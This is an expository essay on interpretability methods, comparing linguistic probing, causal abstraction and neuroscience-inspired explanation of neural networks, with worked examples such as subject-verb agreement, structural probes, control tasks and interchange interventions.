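# Rival standards of explanation in neural network interpretability: probing, causal abstraction and neuroscience

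## Three research traditions and what each set out to explain

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how trained neural networks get from input to output. These networks are the systems behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. Researchers came to the field from several older disciplines with different ideas of what an explanation is, so one group can regard a network as explained while another thinks the work has hardly begun. Those trained in linguistics asked what a network had learned about language. Those trained in causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect, asked what would happen if some variable inside the network had a different value. Neuroscientists asked which model accounts for the activity they had recorded.

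### Networks, activations and language models

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which the next layer takes as its input. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

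A representation is a pattern of activations that researchers take to carry information about something. For example, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a toy network in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two units. One unit subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace a negative result with zero. If the inputs are equal, both units output 0, and if they differ, one unit outputs 1 and the other 0. Together, the units carry information about whether the inputs are the same or different. Neither does so reliably alone, because each can output 0 in both cases.

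A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps of the transformer, the design used in today's large models. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors based on the surrounding text, using components called attention heads to bring in information from other positions. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related part if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

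### Why full access is not enough

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in its computation, change one and run the network again. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But access alone does not produce understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Those weights describe the network completely, but a person who has them all still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

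Lillicrap and Kording base their diagnosis on how far a description can be shortened. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and the rules players have found leave out a great deal. They suspect that a network that has learned a lot about a complicated world is like Go, because most of what it contains came from its training data, which cannot be compressed. They recommend studying the architecture, training objective and learning rule instead, since people can state these in a page or two and use them to build other systems.

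That is a conjecture, and they allowed that someone might yet find a compact description of a trained network. Researchers have found such descriptions for some small networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The algorithm was readable, but few people would have thought to look for it.

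Neuroscientists faced this problem before language models were common. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers an artificial network for which the investigator knows every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history. Even with no measurement problems, the investigator still has to decide what a statement of understanding would look like and which measurements it would have needed.

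### The keys to the cabinet

The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" serves as an example throughout. The next word can be "are" but not "is", because an English verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, here "keys". The example comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), an early study of grammar in neural networks. It is difficult because "cabinet", a singular noun, comes between the plural "keys" and the verb. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. A system that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will choose "is".

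Most sentences contain no attractor. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, without the other words that reveal its structure. The network still correctly predicted whether the verb was singular or plural in about 96 percent of cases from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to 46 percent, close to guessing. Attractor sentences are therefore a much better test than ordinary ones of whether a system tracks grammatical structure. Linguists have long cited agreement as evidence that people do track it.

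To test a language model on subject-verb agreement, researchers give it a sentence up to the verb and compare its scores for the singular and plural forms. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) says the model passes if the correct form gets the higher score. If "are" is correct, a model that gives it a probability of 30 percent and "is" 10 percent passes, and so does one that gives them 11 and 10 percent.

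### Linguistics, causal inference and neuroscience

Suppose a model passes. What remains to explain depends on who is asking.

Researchers in natural language processing began publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside networks as early as 2016, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024). By 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. They borrowed well-defined categories from linguistics, such as subject, number and part of speech, and carefully built test sentences. This gave them an advantage over people who examine a network without knowing what to look for. Some of them train probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A probe could test whether the activations at "cabinet" contain the information that the subject is plural, and in which layers. Others study only the model's behavior, such as whether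 it still chooses correctly when the nouns, the distance and the sentence structure change.

Borrowed categories may not be the ones the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish work that starts from human concepts and looks for matching components from work that takes a network apart and then asks what each part does. They consider the second kind necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people do not. For example, a search for digit carrying would have missed the modular-addition network's method.

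Causal inference supplied causal abstraction with a view of explanation. Geiger and colleagues adopt a philosophical account in which explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, and so being able to answer "what-if-things-were-different" questions. Their formal tool is the causal model, a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one of these functions by fixing its variable at a chosen value, and the rest of the model runs as usual. A neural network fits this format well because its activations can serve as variables and a researcher can set any of them. Researchers write an algorithm as a causal model and compare it with the network under intervention. For example, they might test whether some internal state plays the role of "number of the subject". If it does, replacing it with the corresponding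 state from "The key to the cabinets" should make the model switch from "are" to "is".

Neuroscience, by contrast, studies a system that nobody designed and that instruments can observe only in part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the field's idea of an explanation changed. Early work looked for single cells that responded to an oriented bar or a face. Later work asked what many cells carry jointly, and later still how their joint activity evolves over time. In each period, neuroscientists who turned to artificial networks brought with them a focus on measured responses and statistical methods for relating one set of responses to another. Researchers also found that units in artificial vision networks help to model biological neurons. A neuroscientist would want to know whether the model's activations on the cabinet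 sentence predict the brain activity of people reading it, or whether sentences that produce similar activations in the model also produce similar brain activity.

These labels describe researchers' training and habits, and many researchers work in more than one tradition. Neuroscientists record from brain regions, but they also stimulate and silence them. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early studies of single neurons in language networks checked their findings by intervention. Researchers in the three traditions differ mostly in which kind of evidence they treat as sufficient and which they treat as preliminary.

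A different program came from the company OpenAI, where in March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study networks as biologists study cells, tracing individual neurons and weights one at a time. They worked mainly on an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and made three claims, which they labeled speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, properties such as a curve or a floppy ear, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. The second was that weights join features into circuits, which carry out algorithms that a person can read. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their best-documented case was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They supported it with seven lines of evidence, including tests with synthetic images of curves at many angles (a method from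 visual neuroscience) and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the behavior of the original neurons. They held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, which makes a claim to understand it falsifiable. They admitted that their evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. Some neurons were also hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons to save space. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work, and it later became the name of a research community that developed largely apart from the linguistic one.

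### Marr's three levels

Researchers in all three traditions cite the same framework when they say what kind of explanation they want. In his book *Vision*, the computational neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't change the bill, that buying nothing will cost nothing, and that returning an item will cancel its price. The algorithmic level covers how the device does it, including a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the procedure is the same,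 since a child with a pencil and a machine with gears can both follow it.

Marr stressed that the choice of representation matters because each representation makes some information easy to extract and the rest hard. Arabic numerals, for example, make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary numerals do the reverse.

In the cabinet example, the computational level consists of the agreement rule and the reason the model follows it, namely that training rewards correct prediction of what people write. At the algorithmic level, the model could use any of several procedures. It might identify the head of the subject and keep its number until the verb. It might instead make the verb agree with the first noun, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one after "Inside the cabinet the keys". The implementation is the activations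 and weights that carry out the procedure.

Applying the three levels to a trained network takes more than describing how it was built. Keller and Eisenmann point out that in one sense all three are already known, since engineers wrote the training objective, specified the matrix multiplications and built the hardware. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls such an application trivial. Such an application treats the vectors as the representation and the running of the network as the algorithm, but leaves out what the vectors stand for and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. The algorithmic level has no content until someone supplies an interpretation, and the traditions disagree about what makes an interpretation correct.

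They also assign methods to different levels, so their shared vocabulary has not settled what a given experiment is evidence for. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places the geometry of population activity at the algorithmic level, along with encoding and decoding models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places representational geometry at the implementation level, along with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. Geiger and colleagues, however, use the same type of intervention to argue about which algorithm a network runs.

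Some explanations of a network's behavior do not refer to its internals. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when the answer was 29. They attribute the difference to training on text, which favors frequent outputs, because 30 appears in writing more often than 29. This explanation predicts where the model will fail but does not describe how it counts.

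### When an account is good enough

Such an explanation may be enough for a user who wants to know when to distrust the model's counting, but a researcher who wants to repair the counting needs more. Sharkey and colleagues include such purposes in their definition of understanding. For them, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Hu and colleagues ask instead for a chain of inferences, in which a researcher shows that information is present, then that the network uses it, then what role the component plays and how the roles fit together.

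Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability research lacked consensus on what to study, which methods to use, and how to evaluate the results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still called mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, counts six research orientations that have diverged.

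Marr's framework of levels had changed before. An earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Marr's collaborator Poggio (2012) added learning and evolution, and argued that what scientists accept as an explanation changes with their community. In the early decades of molecular biology, identifying the gene responsible for a disease counted as understanding the disease. It no longer does, because biologists now know that genes usually act in complicated networks of reactions. The same questions of when an explanation is good enough, and who decides, arise for neural networks.

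## Probing as explanation by what can be decoded

Researchers who came from linguistics start with grammar when they explain a language model. Linguists had already labeled large collections of sentences by hand with categories such as noun, subject and clause, but developers train language models on plain text without those labels. If a researcher can still decode the categories from a model's activations, the model has learned distinctions that linguists had drawn independently. The layer where the categories are easiest to decode is then a clue to how the model is organized.

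There is also reason to expect such categories, since they can help a model predict text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about a method described below, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A likely next sentence has the chef buying ingredients and going back to the restaurant. An unlikely one has the chef trying another store because this one had no food, even though the example contains the words "the store was out of food" in that order. A model predicts better if it connects "was" with "chef". Tests of a model's behavior can show that it makes such connections but not how. To use a probe, a researcher has to commit to a hypothesis about the form in which activations encode a category. If the hypothesis is right, the probe can extract the category.

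### How a probe works

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed translation networks in three steps. They first trained networks to translate between pairs of languages. They then froze the networks' weights, because further training could change the representations under study, and saved the activation vector for each word in a set of input sentences. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict a word's part of speech from its vector alone, and tested it on sentences it had not been trained on. Repeating the last two steps for each layer shows which layer's vectors give the most accurate predictions.

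In the cabinet example, a researcher would collect the activations at "cabinet" and at similar positions in thousands of sentences, label each vector "singular" or "plural" according to the sentence's subject, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe classifies the rest accurately, the subject's number is decodable at that position.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For each possible label, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the label with the highest total. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more layers of units between the activations and the labels, so it can detect more complicated patterns. Both kinds take a whole layer's activations as input, so they can find information that no single unit carries.

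In Belinkov and colleagues' two-layer networks, the first layer was better than the second for predicting parts of speech and word forms, although adding the second layer improved the translations. They concluded that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers focus more on meaning. They also found that more information about Arabic grammar could be decoded from networks translating Arabic into English than from those translating it into Hebrew, whose grammar is much closer to Arabic's. Better translations into English may not explain this difference, because a network trained only to reproduce its Arabic input did so almost perfectly, yet its representations were worse for predicting Arabic grammar. The quality of the networks' output therefore could not have revealed how much grammatical information was decodable from their representations.

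Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, had applied the method to vectors that represent whole sentences. They tested whether probes could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. Some vectors came from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. Given enough dimensions, probes on these vectors picked the right one of eight length ranges 82 to 87 percent of the time, and with the largest vectors a probe could tell which of two words came first in 91 percent of cases. Other vectors were plain averages of word vectors. Averaging isn't designed to record length, but probes still picked the right range 45 to 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score. Length was decodable only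 as a by-product of averaging, because when more vectors are averaged, their positive and negative values cancel more completely and the result is closer to zero.

### The order of BERT's layers

Older language software worked in stages. It labeled parts of speech, then found the grammatical structure, then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for these stages in BERT, a transformer that Google had trained mainly to fill in missing words.

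They used two measures on the 24-layer version. For the first, a probe with access to all the layers learned how much weight to give each one. For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer raised the score. Both measures gave the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order.

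The information is less localized than the title suggests. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, but for some semantic tasks the learned weights were spread almost evenly across the network. The two measures also gave different locations for many tasks, with the biggest gains in layers 1 to 7 but the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues.

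The order of the stages is an average over many sentences, and the network processes some of them partly in reverse. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organization, the team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing that got smoked. Tenney and colleagues also cautioned that a probe's success does not reveal how the network uses the information.

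### Syntax trees as distances

Most probes predict one label at a time, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for a whole syntax tree. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", "keys" is one link from "are", while "cabinet" is three links away, through "to" and "keys", although it stands next to the verb. If a network's representations contain these distances, they contain the information needed to match the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet".

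Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that one linear transformation, the same for all sentences, turns tree distances into distances between vectors. If x and y are the vectors for two words and B is a matrix, the squared distance is

d(x, y)² = ‖B(x − y)‖²

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B, which contains all of the probe's parameters, to make these sums as close as possible to the tree distances for all pairs of words in a collection of parsed sentences.

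Squared distances suit trees. Suppose B maps "are" to the point (0, 0, 0), "keys" to (1, 0, 0), "to" to (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" to (1, 1, 1). The squared distances from "are" to the other three words are then 1, 2 and 3, which match the numbers of links exactly. Without squaring, the last two would be about 1.41 and 1.73. Hewitt and Manning chose the squared version because it worked better in practice.

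Joining the words by the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance produces a tree. The probe recovered 82.5 percent of the correct links from the best layer of the larger BERT, 77.0 percent from ELMo, a recurrent language model, and 59.8 percent from an untrained network of ELMo's size. Joining each word to the next gave 48.9 percent. The correlation between true and predicted distances was 0.86 for BERT. A probe with only 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as larger ones, although BERT's vectors have 1,024, so the trees take up a small part of the space. A second probe, which matched the length of a vector to a word's depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence about 90 percent of the time.

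The recovered trees are approximate. According to the blog post, on sentences with several attractors the probe kept subject and verb close together but also attached "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more complex probe would almost certainly recover more links, but they kept theirs simple to test a claim about the geometry of the representations. A powerful classifier might learn to parse on its own, and *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) notes that a syntactic probe differs from a parser mainly in how the researcher intends to use it.

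The distances do not show the type or direction of the link between two words. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore extended the method with a "polar probe", which aims to recover type and direction as well as distance.

### Baselines and control tasks

High accuracy can come from the representation or from the probe. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained networks with an untrained one that kept its random initial weights. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. The untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags.

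Even random weights mix information about neighboring words into each vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough training data memorizes combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighboring word, and the untrained network beat every trained one. When they cut the probe's training data to 1 percent, the untrained network did worse than every trained network on both tagging tasks, and worse than simply giving each word its most common tag. The comparison supports the view that training teaches a network syntax, but the size of the advantage depends on how much data the researcher gives the probe.

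Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, left the network alone and changed the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it everywhere. "Cabinet" might always count as a verb and "keys" always as a preposition. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For ELMo's first layer, the figures in percent were:

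| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large MLP also gets 92.8 percent on arbitrary labels, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units lowers its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and raises its selectivity almost fourfold. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain such a probe, did not reliably help.

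Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make the word easier to identify, and a word's identity is a strong hint about its part of speech. The same effect could explain the first-layer advantage in translation networks.

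The method assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe and not the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this. Its probing method reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. A vector that identifies a word already contains everything needed to look up that word's random label, so the labels are less independent of the representation than they seem. Preferring selective probes could also mean missing information that the representation contains. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends, an MLP was more accurate than the simplest probe, 92.3 to 89.0 percent, but its selectivity was slightly negative.

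### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that a probe's score should include the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors for some words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags, each label takes about 5.5 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, a label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0.15 at 90 percent. Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to give him one. This total, the description length, is short when the labels follow from the vectors by a simple rule.

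There are two ways to include the probe in the code length. The variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code sends the labels in blocks, starting with 0.1 percent of them uncompressed. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. A probe that learns from few examples therefore gives a short code.

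Voita and Titov tested the variational code on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large MLP was more accurate on random labels (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). The description length was shorter for the real parts of speech, as it should be, at 163 kilobits against 267. At the first layer the gap widened to 85 against 470. Of the ten probe sizes and depths they tried on the word vectors, eight ranked the two tasks wrongly by accuracy and none did by description length.

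The measure also separated trained from untrained networks in most cases, but not all. For coreference at ELMo's second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the network with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). The two codes usually agree but are not interchangeable. Each depends on the type of probe and the training method that Alice and Bob have agreed on, so description length measures what is simple for that kind of probe.

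### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the purpose of probing itself. If it is to find out how much information a representation holds about a label, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A network computes R from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover S from R, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. Under that assumption, BERT's representation of a sentence holds exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

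The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps sentences distinct. All such layers contain the same information by this measure, so asking which of them has it makes no sense, and a network with random weights can hold as much as a trained one. This view also removes the worry that a probe has "just learned the task". A weak probe only underestimates the information, so researchers should use the best one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks on similar grounds. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favors those that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

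Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far practice is from the theorem. They trained deep probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors determine the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so they cannot contain less information than fastText's. But the probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed such theoretically impossible results to limited training data. On grammatical dependencies, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12 percent.

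So even their strongest probes measured how easily information could be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues recommended making ease of extraction the goal of probing, but left others to define it. They acknowledged that simple probes have an advantage, since they may reveal whether later processing can easily use the information. An encrypted sentence contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Each layer of a network is also limited in what it can compute. Each layer starts with weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer could read in one step whatever a linear probe can read. This is the best reason to care about linear decodability in particular, and it depends on what the network could do with the information.

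### From brain scans to reasoning models

A linear probe is essentially the pattern analysis that neuroscientists were using on brain scans well before anyone probed a language model. They record activity at many points in the brain while a person looks at, say, faces and houses, train a linear classifier to predict from this activity which one the person saw, and test it on held-out scans. They then compare brain regions, as Tenney and colleagues compared layers. With a brain, however, a failure to decode may be due to the scanner, which averages over very many neurons and adds noise.

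The argument about information also applies to vision. Everything a person can tell about an object by sight is already in the signals from the retina, but a linear classifier could not easily decode the object's identity from them. The visual pathway changes the form of the information, and decoding measures that form.

Probes remain in wide use, and linguists now use them to ask more specific questions than whether a model represents trees at all. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains a structural probe at each layer of a language model and scores it separately on 42 grammatical relations. The training ignores the names of the relations, so the scores show how well each one can be decoded from the model's geometry. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains the probe on standard dependency trees but uses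 its distances to test an account from Minimalist syntax, the framework associated with Noam Chomsky. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, linear probes have also become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, where many of the earlier criticisms still apply.

Some of the remedies have also spread. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random labels to check that a probe has not merely memorized, for example, that "walk" is a verb. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

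*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict from an internal state whether patching in that state will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position doesn't help tell successes from failures. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers of interest, and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

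## Causal abstraction as explanation by algorithm

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not what the rest of the network does with it. Researchers from causal inference therefore set a different standard. They write a short algorithm that a person can follow, match its variables to parts of the network, and then change those parts. The algorithm explains the network if every change has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

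The Stanford AI Lab argues in a blog post that a list of a network's arithmetic operations leaves out what people usually want to know, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A short algorithm can answer such questions, but only if it accurately describes how the network works. A plausible algorithm for how a network adds numbers may be the wrong description even if the network always adds correctly. If the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the matched parts, people can reason about it and apply their conclusions to the network.

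Networks also suit this kind of test better than patients or economies do, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, change one number inside it the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A doctor cannot find out how a patient who took one drug would have fared on another.

### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied an early version of this approach to language models, using causal mediation analysis, a method from causal inference. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a network, a change to the input takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place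 of aspirin.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. Write y(x, z) for the ratio when the input contains the word x but the mediator has the value it would take for the word z. The three effects are then

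total = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 92.6. The researcher measures the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the mediator at its original value, and the indirect effect by keeping "nurse" but giving the mediator the value it would have had with "man".

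To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues changed the pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In a small GPT-2 with 144 heads, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The effects of the individual heads added up to nearly the effect of changing all the heads at once, so the heads seem to work mostly independently. The bias came from training, since the average total effect on sentences about professions was 112.28 for the trained model and 0.12 for one with random weights.

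Mediation analysis finds the components that carry an effect and measures how much they carry, but it does not show what each component computes. For example, two neurons could contribute equally to a sum even though one holds the total of the first two numbers and the other holds the total of the last two. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a hypothesis about what each one represents.

### Adding three numbers

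*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to test such a hypothesis on a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One possible algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. It can be written as a causal model with variables for the inputs, S and the output, and rules for computing S from a and b, and the output from S and c. This is the high-level model, and the network, with its activations as variables, is the low-level one.

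An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and gives a rule for translating the activations there into values of the variable. Suppose the alignment assigns S to a group of neurons in the middle layer. An interchange intervention tests this assignment with two inputs, called the base and the source.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, and the outputs are 6 and 15. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the source and records the activations of the chosen neurons. Next, the researcher runs the network on the base, overwriting the same neurons with the recorded activations before the later layers compute the output. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 12. If the output is still 6,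 swapping those activations made no difference. If it is 15, the neurons probably carry the sum of all three numbers.

Even an output of 12 would not show that the neurons hold a + b. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so swapping the sum of any two numbers would raise the output by 6, and neurons that held b + c would also produce 12. The choice of inputs determines which hypotheses a swap can rule out. The Stanford AI Lab's version of the example uses (1, 3, 5) as the base, so the output should be 14 if the neurons hold a + b, 13 if they hold a + c, and 12 if they hold b + c.

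With inputs from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and also when the researcher swaps the neurons assigned to c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The general condition is

τ(N after i) = A after τ(i)

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and τ translates activations and interventions into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

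Trained networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the measure equals ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score badly on swaps because it reaches the right answers by a different method from the algorithm's.

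*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the measure and also turned the test into a training method. Researchers choose where S should be, rather than searching a finished network for it, and train the network to give the predicted output after each swap and the right answers to ordinary inputs.

### Entailment and negation

The first tests on language used natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. An algorithm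 for the task needs only one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns, which it reverses if the sentences contain "not".

A BERT model trained on a standard dataset was right on 94.4 percent of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2 percent of those with it, apparently because it treated the two kinds alike. Further training on negated pairs raised its accuracy on pairs with "not" to 90.0 percent, even though the test pairs used different nouns from the training pairs. This suggested that BERT had learned to reverse the relation but did not show that it computed the relation as a separate step.

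Geiger, Richardson and Potts chose the most promising of 36 locations in the network and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest had 98 members, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be less than one hundred-millionth. The match is not due to chance, but the largest group covers less than 4 percent of the examples. A more thorough search might find larger groups, since this one covered a single location and used a shortcut to build them.

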